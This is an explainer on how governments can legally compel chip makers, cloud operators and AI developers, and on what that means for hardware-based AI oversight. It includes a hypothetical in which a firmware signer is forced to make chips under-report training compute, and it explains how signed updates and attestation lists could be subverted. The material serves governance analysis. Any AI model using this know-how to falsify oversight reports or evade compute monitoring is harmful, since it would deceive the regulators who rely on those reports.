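# Legal compulsion of technology providers and the exposure of AI oversight systems to state coercion

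## What is legal compulsion of a technology provider, and why does it matter for AI oversight?

Legal compulsion of a technology provider is a state's use of law to make a company act on the systems it runs. The company may have to hand over data, change how a product works or cut off customers, and the law often forbids it to mention the order. Telephone companies, email services and phone makers have faced such powers for decades. These powers matter for the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) because oversight proposals rely on similar companies: chip makers whose products would report what they compute, cloud operators that would pass on records of use, and developers that control who can reach a model. Together, these systems and the organisations that run them form an AI governance infrastructure.

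Suppose a company called Tally writes the software that counts the computation each chip in a data centre performs and reports the total to a regulator. Developers must report any model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. Tally digitally signs each version of its software, and the chips run only software with its signature. The government of Tally's home country then orders it to sign a different version, which will report 9 × 10^25 operations for a training run that used 3 × 10^26. The laboratory behind that run works for the defence ministry.

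Tally does not exist, but such reporting is a serious idea. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that would meter their own activity and sign the measurements, so that a regulator could check where the figures came from. The United States did use the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110.

### Three kinds of order

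A data order requires a provider to hand over information that it already holds or can reach. For example, a court can order an email company to give the police the messages in one suspect's account, which the company can do because it can read what it stores. Police routinely ask software makers for data in criminal investigations, according to *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, an American Civil Liberties Union guide for developers covered by CircleID (2018). A data order to Tally might ask for last year's reports from one data centre.

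A capability order requires a provider to build or keep the technical means of giving access, whether or not anyone yet wants a particular file. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple such an order, called a technical capability notice (TCN) in British law. It concerned cloud storage that Apple had designed so that only the owner of the data could unlock it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the government wanted a "blanket capability to view fully encrypted material", not merely help with one account. The *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice*, from the British think tank Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), explains that a provider under such a notice must retain a way to remove the protection for any user. A capability order therefore produces an access mechanism, which is a feature that someone builds or keeps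 in a system so that a person other than its user can read, alter or stop what the system does. Later data orders can then use that mechanism.

A service order requires a provider to withdraw, restrict or continue a service. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, saying it had no other way to be sure of complying, although the directive did not require this, as the digital-policy project CADE noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The Commerce Department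 then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The order to Tally is a capability order. The false-reporting version does not exist until Tally writes it or agrees to sign it, so Tally has nothing to hand over before then.

All of these orders have a law behind them, and a company that thinks an order is unlawful may be able to challenge it. Informal pressure, such as an official calling the chief executive to appeal to patriotism and perhaps hint at a contract, has no such legal force. The company is free to refuse, though refusing may have consequences. The ACLU tells developers that they have the right to refuse any request that isn't backed by a court order. That advice is for American criminal investigations and does not carry over well to orders from ministers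 or agencies. The British notice to Apple and the American directive to Anthropic were both binding, though neither was a court order.

In secret cooperation, the company helps willingly and both sides hide it. Outsiders can't tell this apart from a secret order, because they see nothing in either case. British law bars a company from revealing that it has received a TCN, and the public knows of the one to Apple only through a leak. The Internet Society's *Encryption Under Threat* adds that it is unclear whether other companies have received similar orders. There is little public evidence about the signing of altered software, which is the act that matters in Tally's case. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) warned that governments "might coerce or bribe vendors" to sign compromised updates and send them to chosen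 users, but it cited no case of this. Three years later, the ACLU guide said it was uncertain whether governments had already sought orders to subvert an update channel, although it treated the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software for unlocking an iPhone as proof that the risk was real.

### Keys and signatures

What a government can get from such an order depends on who holds which key. In computing, a key is a number, usually a very long one. An encryption key is used to scramble or unscramble data, and anyone with the unscrambling key can read the data. A signing key is used to mark software or messages as authentic, and devices accept what has been signed with it.

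Signing keys come in pairs, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. A small example shows how the pair works under RSA, one of the older methods. Suppose Tally's public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. A standard procedure reduces each version of the software to a number called its fingerprint, and the unaltered version has the fingerprint 4. To sign that version, Tally raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides the result by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which Tally sends out with the software.

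The chip knows only the 33 and the 3. It raises the signature to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4. The remainder matches the fingerprint, so the chip installs the software. If a thief tampers with the software on the way, the fingerprint changes, say to 5. The old signature still leads to 4, the numbers disagree, and the chip refuses the update. To make a signature that fits, the thief would need the 7. (With numbers this small anyone could find it by trial. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, which puts the search out of practical reach.)

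Now the government orders Tally to sign the altered version. Tally raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 14. The chip raises 14 to the 3rd power, divides by 33, gets a remainder of 5, and installs the update. The arithmetic is the same whether Tally signed freely or under threat of prosecution, so whoever controls the private key decides what the device will run.

A device can use a signature to check who signed a piece of software, but not whether the code is safe. Intruders sometimes exploit this by slipping malicious code into a software company's build process, so that the company unknowingly signs it. Microsoft's *Supply chain attacks* describes how the code then runs with the same trust and permissions as the genuine program. The ACLU guide lists "legal compulsion" beside technical attack and economic coercion as ways someone can misuse a secret key. It also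 points out that the key's holder can send an altered update to one target while every other customer receives the normal one. Tally's altered version might therefore reach a single data centre and leave no trace anywhere else.

The government could also demand the key itself, the number 7. That would formally be a data order, since the key is information Tally already has. But it would give away far more than any set of files, because the government could then sign whatever it liked without Tally's help or knowledge.

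### Firmware, roots of trust and attestation

Tally's program is firmware, the low-level software that controls a piece of hardware. Firmware is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off, as *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, explains. On many devices nobody ever changes the firmware, but being able to change it is attractive on AI chips because a signed update can add new functions to chips already in use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal on AI and national security, discusses chips that would disable themselves after crossing an unauthorised border, and notes that their firmware can be changed without any physical redesign.

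A chip that checks signatures needs a public key that it does not check against anything else, and a component to do the checking. This is a root of trust, a key or hardware component that every later check depends on without verifying it. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* gives the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted". According to NIST's project page *Roots of Trust*, manufacturers often build the root into the hardware, where malicious software cannot tamper with it. That protects the chip against an intruder and against an owner who wants to replace the public key, but not against the lawful holder of the matching private key.

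So far the chip has checked Tally's software. The regulator, who may be a thousand kilometres away, also wants to check the chip. This can be done through attestation, in which the device issues a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, which writes internet standards, divides the work among an attester, which produces evidence about itself, a verifier, which checks that evidence against a policy, and a relying party, which acts on the result. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip would generate its own key pair, keep the private key inside, and place the public key in a registry. The chip's key pair is separate from Tally's. The chip can use its private key to sign a statement that, in effect, it is number 8812 and is running the software with fingerprint 5.

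That statement would be true even after the government's order. Whether the verifier notices a problem depends on its list of approved fingerprints. If the regulator simply takes the list from Tally, and Tally has added version 5 to it under the same order, the chip passes. If the regulator or an independent laboratory examines each version before approving it, an unexamined version 5 will not be on the list, and the verifier will notice. Attestation defends well against a data centre that tampers with its own reports, but when a government compels Tally, attestation is only as reliable as the list.

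A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. The industry calls its use confidential computing, which the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines as protecting data in use inside a hardware-based environment that supports attestation. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* describes how keys linked to the processor create the protected space and support attestation, a signed proof that the hardware and firmware are correctly configured. Cloud companies already use this to run customers' programs without seeing the data. For AI oversight, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a model inside such an environment without obtaining its weights, the numbers that make it up. They warn that current designs are not meant to withstand an untrusted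 operator with physical access to the machine.

Tally would want its counter to run inside the shield, where the data centre can't reach it. But the shield protects any code Tally signs. If the altered version runs inside, the data centre's staff would have difficulty noticing what it does.

### The state as enforcer and as abuser

A provider of private messaging or storage can design its system so that only users hold the keys, which leaves it with nothing readable to hand over when it receives a data order. FIPR objects that the British notice removes this protection, because once the provider can unlock the data, criminals can blackmail its staff and "any government in the world" can serve them with a legal order.

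AI oversight cannot use the same answer, because its purpose is to let someone other than the user of the chips inspect or restrict the computation. This requires an access mechanism, and some person or organisation has to control it. A state with power over that person or organisation can order them to use the mechanism for another purpose.

O'Gara and colleagues favour research into these mechanisms, but they warn that a government body monitoring AI chips might learn a great deal about companies and the population at large, and might also gain control over which AI activities go ahead. They expect suspicion of anything that resembles the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Worries about privacy and about flaws in the technology kept that chip from wide adoption. They also note that authoritarian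 governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so the added harm is unclear. As a safeguard, they suggest that monitoring could be limited to the most powerful data-centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Laws could also limit what officials may see and do, designers could open the mechanisms to public inspection, and chips could enforce agreed rules themselves, which would leave less data to share. Narrow monitoring is a fair reply to the fear of mass surveillance, but it does little for Tally, where the right chips are already being monitored and the harm is a false report to people who rely on it. Their suggestion that chips reject any update to the mechanism unless several international parties have agreed to it is more relevant to Tally, because Tally's signature alone would not be enough.

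Yet most proposals also count on the state to enforce the rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use firmware to make smuggled chips useless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chip operating licences that would expire unless a regulator or treaty partner renewed them with a signature from its private key. Companies also accept state enforcement in principle, at least in public. In its statement objecting to the June 2026 directive, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Its complaint was about how the government had used that power, and on what evidence.

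The same government can therefore enforce AI rules and abuse the means of enforcement at the same time. Tally's regulator wants an accurate count, while the defence ministry wants a low one and may sincerely regard the deception as a matter of national security. Exempting Tally from all orders would not solve this, because the regulator must be able to make it repair a faulty counter or apply a new threshold. Foreign governments that rely on the count cannot see secret orders, so they have little reason to trust Tally's assurance that it has never received one, even when it is true.

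*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the proposals, concludes that enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical", so designers can still choose who will control it. Under *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the power to set a chip's rules could lie with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that accept an update only if all, or a large fraction, of the parties to an agreement have signed it. The June directive, which concerned access to models, needed no special chip because the developer could switch its models off.

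## Which laws let a state order a provider to build or keep access?

Britain and Australia have laws written for capability orders. The United States has several laws that each provide part of this power, China imposes a general duty to cooperate on every organisation and citizen, and Canada's government has proposed a law. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with phone calls, messages and stored files in mind. No court has published a judgment on whether any of them applies to a company like Tally, which signs the firmware on AI chips, so for now any answer about such companies is an interpretation of the wording.

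### Britain: the technical capability notice

Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, to give a technical capability notice (TCN) to a telecommunications operator. The notice requires the operator to be able to help when an agency later has a warrant to intercept messages or interfere with equipment, or an authorisation to collect records of who contacted whom. According to the Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), any duty concerning encryption covers only protection applied by the operator or by a contractor on its behalf. If a customer encrypts a file with someone else's software before uploading it, the storage company does not have to be able to decrypt it.

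Officials, including intelligence staff, usually approach the company informally long before any technical capability notice (TCN) exists. The minister must consult the company before giving a notice, and must take into account the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. The minister may give the notice only if he or she considers it necessary for securing the capability and considers its demands proportionate to that aim. A TCN may contain only obligations listed in regulations that Parliament has approved, so the minister cannot invent a new kind of duty for one company. The regulations may include obligations to remove "electronic protection".

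A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act, the commissioner applies the principles of judicial review to the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. Broadly, the commissioner checks whether those conclusions are lawful and reasonable, rather than making the policy choice afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the head of the oversight body, whose refusal is final. The company has no stated right to address a commissioner at this stage, and gains one only if it later asks for a review.

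Neither the company nor its staff may reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. The code suggests that the minister might allow disclosure to a legal adviser, a contractor helping to build the capability, or another operator whose systems it affects. The company may speak to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office without permission. The government justifies the secrecy by arguing that criminals would switch services if they knew which ones the police could read. The minister can enforce both secrecy and compliance through the civil courts. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it, which again needs a commissioner's approval.

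A company that objects can refer the notice back to the minister. The Technical Advisory Board then examines the technical requirements and the cost to the company, while a Judicial Commissioner examines proportionality. Both must let the company present evidence. The minister can then revoke the notice, but needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to change or confirm it. The *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* rules of 2025 allow 180 days for the whole process, unless the minister, the company and a commissioner agree to extend it.

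During the review the company does not have to comply with the part it disputes. Before 2024 it could also keep redesigning the service, but the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* forbids changes during the review that would reduce the company's ability to help with warrants. Suppose a storage company challenges a notice in March and had planned to launch end-to-end encryption in May, which would stop it from reading its customers' files. It must now delay the launch until the review ends, even though nobody has decided whether the notice was justified.

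The 2024 Act also created the notification notice, which lets the minister require an operator to give notice "a reasonable time" before making changes that would materially affect its ability to help with warrants. The minister can give one only to operators that have already given assistance under the Act. The notice does not need a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and the operator must keep it secret. According to the code, the minister cannot use it to veto the change, but early warning leaves time to prepare a TCN, which could require the operator to keep the old capability.

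The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *UK's Investigatory Powers Act Could Negatively Impact Cybersecurity* argues that the government should not use these powers to delay critical security updates, better encryption or new protections for users. The rules partly address this objection, because a company under a notification notice need not report a change that merely fixes a defect, and the code permits routine security patches during a review. New encryption has no such exemption, and under the code a company might have to report adding it. The powers are therefore more likely to slow new protections than to leave faults unrepaired.

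The minister can give a TCN to a company outside the United Kingdom, as happened with Apple, and require it to act abroad. But the minister can bring proceedings to enforce a notice against a foreign company only if the notice supports interception or the targeted collection of communications records. The minister cannot do so if it supports equipment interference, the legal term for hacking a device. If Tally were a foreign company, an order to sign altered firmware would probably count as supporting equipment interference, so the minister could not enforce it.

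### Would British notices cover AI companies?

The Act's definitions are broad. A telecommunication system is any system for transmitting communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy, and "communication" includes signals between things and signals that control apparatus. A service that helps people create, manage or store communications can count as a telecommunications service. The code expressly includes cloud-based services, so a cloud operator with British customers is the clearest example. An AI developer that runs a chatbot also seems to be covered, because it stores and handles its users' messages, but under the code an application provider counts only so far as it provides a telecommunications service.

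A chip maker that has no further contact with its products after selling them is a poor fit. One that runs a server exchanging signed messages with chips in British data centres fits better, because it arguably controls a system that carries signals between things. Tally would be in that position, since it sends out updates and receives reports from the chips.

Even so, a TCN would be an awkward way to get a false count. It has to prepare for a warrant or authorisation under the Act, and these powers mainly serve to obtain information. A hidden copy of a laboratory's computing logs would suit that purpose, but a false total would give the agencies no information. Tally might also be too small, since it may have only a few hundred data centres as customers. According to the code, a company that serves fewer than 10,000 persons will not receive a notice to build interception or equipment-interference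 capabilities.

The national security notice, under section 252, is the more dangerous power for Tally. It can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including steps to help with anything an intelligence service lawfully does under other Acts. A notice must still be proportionate and approved by a commissioner, but there is no closed list of obligations, and the code says it is impossible to list every step a notice might require. The code's chapter on these notices has no exemption for small companies. Its examples are fairly mild, such as routing a message along a safer path or keeping a pool of trusted staff. The campaign group Privacy International warned in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the government could use the notices to require companies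 to send out false security updates.

That is an advocacy group's interpretation of a power that operates in secret, and Tally could contest it. The main purpose of a national security notice cannot be something that requires a warrant. Tally could argue that changing the software on a customer's chips without the customer's consent interferes with property or equipment, so the government must seek a warrant. The government might reply that the customer had agreed to accept updates. The Act also treats conduct required by a valid notice as lawful for all purposes, so if the notice was valid, Tally could not refuse on the ground that complying would break another British law.

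### Australia: three steps and a ban on systemic weakness

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 gives the state three ways to get help from providers. A technical assistance request is voluntary, and a provider that agrees to one is protected from civil liability. A technical assistance notice compels a provider to give help it can already give. The head of the intelligence agency ASIO, or of a police or anti-corruption agency with interception powers, can issue one. A technical capability notice, which has the same name as the British order, can compel a provider to build an ability it lacks. Only the Attorney-General can issue one, with the communications minister's approval, and the provider normally has 28 days to comment on a draft.

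Neither kind of notice needs a judge's approval, though agencies still need a warrant for anything that ordinarily requires one, such as reading the content of messages. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years. A company that ignores a notice risks a civil penalty, which was about A$10 million when the Act passed. The company has a defence if complying in a foreign country would break that country's law.

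None of these requests or notices may have the effect of making a provider build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or authentication, or leave one unrepaired. The Act counts a new decryption capability as a systemic weakness. It defines the term as a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology", and excludes one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Even a selective weakness breaches the ban if it is likely to endanger the security of anyone else's information.

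The ban's reach depends largely on how large a "class" is. If a class means every phone of one model, the government might be able to demand a weakness that affects only phones of that model running one version of the software. Tools that start out narrow are also disputed. An altered update for one suspect's phone affects nobody else when it is installed, but the company now has code that would work on millions of similar phones, and a thief or another agency might want it. A provider facing a capability notice can ask a retired judge and a technical expert to assess whether the notice would breach the ban. The Attorney-General must consider their report but may disagree with it.

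The Act's broad list of providers includes people who develop or update software likely to run on computers connected to an Australian network, and corporations that manufacture or supply data-processing devices. Under that wording, a chip maker, a cloud operator and an AI developer could receive notices if they had the necessary link to Australia. This is an interpretation, but the Act's wording supports it more easily than the British definitions do.

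If the government wanted Tally to supply altered firmware for only one data centre, it could argue that the weakness was selective and therefore lawful. Tally could reply that the data centre belongs to a cloud company with many customers, and that altered firmware puts all their information at risk. Tally could also point to the Act's limit on concealment. Agencies can ask providers to conceal a covert operation, but not by making false or misleading statements or acting dishonestly. A signed report of a number that Tally knows to be wrong looks very much like a false statement. But that limit is attached to only one item on the Act's long list of things agencies can ask for, and a court might not apply it to the others.

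### Canada: a similar limit in a proposed law

Canada's government proposed comparable powers in June 2025 in Bill C-2, the Strong Borders Act. After criticism from privacy groups and opposition parties, it introduced a separate border bill, C-12, in October without the lawful-access parts. By the end of 2025, Parliament had not passed those parts or a replacement.

Under the June 2025 text, which later drafts may have changed, the cabinet could make regulations requiring "core providers" to build and maintain technical capabilities to give authorised people access to information. The public safety minister could also issue orders to individual electronic service providers, which would have to keep the orders confidential. No judge or independent commissioner would approve an order in advance, although a provider could seek judicial review afterwards. Agencies would still need separate legal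 authority to obtain the data itself.

Under the bill, a provider could refuse to comply if compliance would require it to introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into its electronic protections or would prevent it from fixing one. This resembles the Australian ban, except that the bill let the cabinet define "systemic vulnerability" by regulation, so the government could later narrow the definition that was supposed to limit its own orders.

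The bill defined an electronic service as almost any service that involves creating, storing, processing or transmitting information. Cloud operators and AI developers with Canadian customers would very likely qualify. A chip maker would qualify only if it provided a service as well as hardware, though remote updates or attestation might be enough.

### The United States: a general power and two surveillance laws

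American law has no direct equivalent of the TCN. The oldest relevant statute is the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue all writs (written court orders) "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". When the police cannot carry out a search warrant alone, prosecutors can ask for an order that makes a third party help. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld such an order against the New York Telephone Company, which had refused to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two telephones. Since then, courts have considered how closely a company is connected with the case, how heavy the burden would be and whether the government needs the help.

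The Act does not mention any industry, so a court could in principle issue an order to a chip maker, cloud operator or AI developer within its jurisdiction. Judges have disagreed about whether such an order can require a company to write new software. An order must also serve a case already before the court. Prosecutors investigating the theft of a model's weights might ask Tally to extract logs from a seized server. The defence ministry in Tally's story has no case, so it would struggle to show that a false count could "aid" any court's jurisdiction.

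The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 is closer to a standing capability order. It requires telephone carriers to design their networks so that they can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the government when it has a court order or other lawful authority. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, extended these duties to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. A carrier's employee must take part in any interception inside its switching premises, so the police are not supposed to be able to start one by themselves.

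CALEA also protects encryption more clearly than any of the other laws here. A carrier has no duty to decrypt a customer's communication unless the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Under CALEA, a carrier can therefore offer encryption for which only customers hold the keys. The Act also denies law enforcement agencies the power to dictate the specific design of equipment or services.

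AI companies mostly fall outside CALEA. It exempts "information services", which include storing and processing data for customers, and cloud operators and AI developers have a strong claim to that exemption. Makers of telecommunications switching and transmission equipment must supply carriers with the features they need to comply, but an AI accelerator in a data centre is hard to describe as telephone switching equipment, so a chip maker is probably not covered either.

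### Section 702 and its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government order "electronic communication service providers" to help it collect foreign intelligence. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence prepare a certification containing the procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. The targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually sits in secret, reviews the certification but does not approve each target. The government can then send directives to providers, which must supply the information, facilities or assistance needed and keep the operation secret. The agencies use the power to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, according to *A key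 U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

Congress widened the definition of a provider in April 2024. The intelligence court had ruled that one unnamed company, reportedly a data-centre operator, did not fit the old definition. The new one adds any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. Congress excluded homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, which the new wording might otherwise have covered.

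Directives could already be served on cloud operators before 2024, and probably on AI developers that host customers' conversations. The new wording might also cover a company that maintains AI servers remotely, or a chip maker whose update system gives it access to them. Any directive would have to serve the collection of foreign intelligence. It could plausibly require an American cloud operator to hand over a foreign laboratory's files, which might include records that a foreign regulator relied on. It would be poorly suited to falsifying those records, because falsifying them would not collect intelligence.

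Congress had set section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump signed an extension to 30 April, according to CBS News's *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. Congress then extended it by six more weeks, with a House vote of 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to agree on another extension, according to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group. Section 702's repeal took effect automatically the next day.

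Companies still have to obey the directives they hold. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire, and that the intelligence court can hold a company in contempt for defying its order to comply. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants the law reformed, notes that Yahoo tried to refuse during a similar lapse in 2008 and lost. The court approved the current certification in March 2026, and Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection under the existing court orders must end on 17 March 2027.

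In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November Congress had not settled whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications. The definition of a provider could also change, and the Congressional Research Service lists a Senate bill, S. 3893, that would narrow it. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such an order can also require a named company to assist, so expiry would reduce the number of people under surveillance, but providers could still be compelled to help.

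### China: a general duty to cooperate

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call on organisations and citizens for the necessary help, without needing a court's approval. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' lawful work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the conduct amounts to a crime.

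Lawyers disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law compels a company to do. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not authorise the state to order manufacturers to plant backdoors. The text offers some support for this view. Article 7 contains the words "in accordance with the law", which may mean that an agency needs a more specific legal power before it can make a particular demand. The verb in Article 14 can mean either "request" or "require". Article 8 obliges the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

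The opposite view is that Article 7 imposes a duty with no exception for backdoors, and that other laws supply any missing detail. China's 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law, for example, requires telecoms and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption for preventing and investigating terrorism. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected in 2019 that the Zhong Lun opinion addressed the wrong issue. A company needs a court that will protect it when officials exceed their powers, and Clarke saw little reason to think that Huawei had one. His is the stronger point for anyone deciding whether to rely on a Chinese key holder, because even if Zhong Lun is right about the text, a company that refused a demand would have to persuade the same party-state that made it.

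The law's phrase "all organisations" plainly includes AI companies, and the assistance it requires is not limited to supplying information. A Chinese Tally could still argue that signing a false count is not "necessary" support, but it would have few forums in which to do so.

### How the laws compare

Most limits on orders to weaken security concern encryption, so they do little to protect Tally, which has to keep a signing key. CALEA's exception would not apply to an order to sign altered firmware. Australia's ban is more useful to Tally because it covers authentication as well as encryption, though it still allows orders aimed at a single target.

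| Law | Who orders | Who approves | Secrecy | Reach abroad | Limit on weakening security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: TCN | Secretary of State | Judicial Commissioner | No disclosure without permission | Foreign companies with a British link; only some notices enforceable abroad | No ban; minister must consider the security of systems |
| Britain: national security notice | Secretary of State | Judicial Commissioner | No disclosure without permission | Operators in the United Kingdom only | No ban; minister must consider the security of systems |
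| Australia: technical assistance notice | Head of ASIO or of a law enforcement agency | No judge | Unauthorised disclosure is a crime | Foreign providers with an Australian link | No systemic weakness |
| Australia: technical capability notice | Attorney-General | Communications minister | Unauthorised disclosure is a crime | Foreign providers with an Australian link | No systemic weakness |
| Canada: Bill C-2 as introduced in June 2025 | Cabinet by regulation, or public safety minister by order | No independent approval | Providers must keep orders confidential | Providers that serve people in Canada or do business there | No systemic vulnerability, as cabinet may define it |
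| United States: All Writs Act | Federal court | The same court | Court may seal the order | Companies within the court's jurisdiction | No specific rule; courts consider the burden |
| United States: CALEA | Standing duty set by Congress | No approval for the capability; lawful authority for each interception | General duty is public | Carriers operating in the United States | No duty to decrypt unless the carrier provided the encryption and can undo it |
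| United States: section 702 (repealed June 2026, existing directives in force) | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence court approves the yearly certification | Company must protect the operation's secrecy | Providers within US jurisdiction; targets abroad | No specific rule |
| China: National Intelligence Law | Intelligence agencies | No court | Duty to keep intelligence work secret | Applies to all Chinese organisations and citizens; effect on foreign subsidiaries disputed | No specific rule; general duty to respect rights |

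## What happened when Britain ordered Apple to keep access to iCloud data?

In January 2025, according to press reports, the Home Secretary gave Apple a technical capability notice (TCN) requiring it to keep the ability to read what customers store on iCloud, its online storage service. A few weeks later Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud data protection from Britain. It then brought a case in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, but it has not decided whether the notice is lawful.

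### Who holds the keys to an iCloud account

Under iCloud's standard protection, Apple encrypts customers' data and keeps the keys in its own data centres. If the police bring a warrant for someone's photos, Apple can decrypt them and hand them over.

With Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting, the user's own devices generate and store those keys and Apple never holds them, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. If the police bring the same warrant for an account with ADP, Apple can give them only scrambled copies of the data it covers. ADP covers device backups, photos, notes and stored files, but Apple still holds the keys for iCloud's email, contacts and calendars, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. Apple can't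 rescue users who get locked out, so they must set up a recovery key or a trusted contact before turning ADP on.

A data order is therefore useless for obtaining most of the data that ADP protects. To get that data from Apple, a government needs a capability order that makes Apple either redesign ADP so that Apple keeps a copy of the keys, or stop offering ADP.

### The notice and the withdrawal of ADP

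The Washington Post first reported the order on 7 February 2025, citing sources including a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption. The Times then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed it. The Post expected Apple to stop offering encrypted storage in Britain rather than break its security promises to users, but said this would not satisfy the British demand for access in other countries.

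Apple withdrew ADP from Britain on 21 February. New users there can no longer turn it on, and Apple said existing users would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. Twenty-one months later, Apple had still not set a deadline for them to do so. ADP remains available in other countries.

Apple has never said that a notice was the reason, and The Record pointed out in April 2025 that the law would have forbidden Apple to say so. Apple has said that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" to any of its products, and no public evidence contradicts this.

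Reporters disagree about whether Apple complied by withdrawing ADP. Martin thinks it effectively did, while Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes Apple as withdrawing ADP "rather than comply". The answer depends on the scope of the notice, which is still secret. New British accounts now have only the standard protection, so Apple can unlock them when it receives a warrant. That would mostly satisfy a notice about British users, but not a worldwide one.

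If the notice caused the withdrawal, as seems very likely, then an order can remove a protection without anyone building new access. Apple already had access through the keys in its data centres, and new British customers could no longer opt out of it. Someone searching Apple's code for a new backdoor would have found nothing. An AI oversight system could lose a safeguard in the same way. If Tally were planning a version of its counter that outside auditors could check, an order might lead it to cancel the plan without any change to the software already running on the chips.

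### Neither confirm nor deny

The British government will neither confirm nor deny that any particular notice exists. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that this policy works only if officials apply it consistently. If they denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would reveal which reports were true. The policy dates back to the nineteenth century in interception, but it is not a law, so ministers can depart from it when they choose.

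In Apple's case the Home Office also wanted the court proceedings kept secret. On 28 February 2025 it asked the tribunal to keep the existence of Apple's claim private, and on 5 March it asked it not to list the coming hearing publicly. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the judges, Singh and Johnson (2025), called an entirely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. The tribunal's website announced a hearing for 14 March without naming the parties. The BBC, nine other media organisations and five members of the US Congress argued for openness. The hearing was still held in private, because admitting anyone else would have revealed what the Home Office was asking to keep secret.

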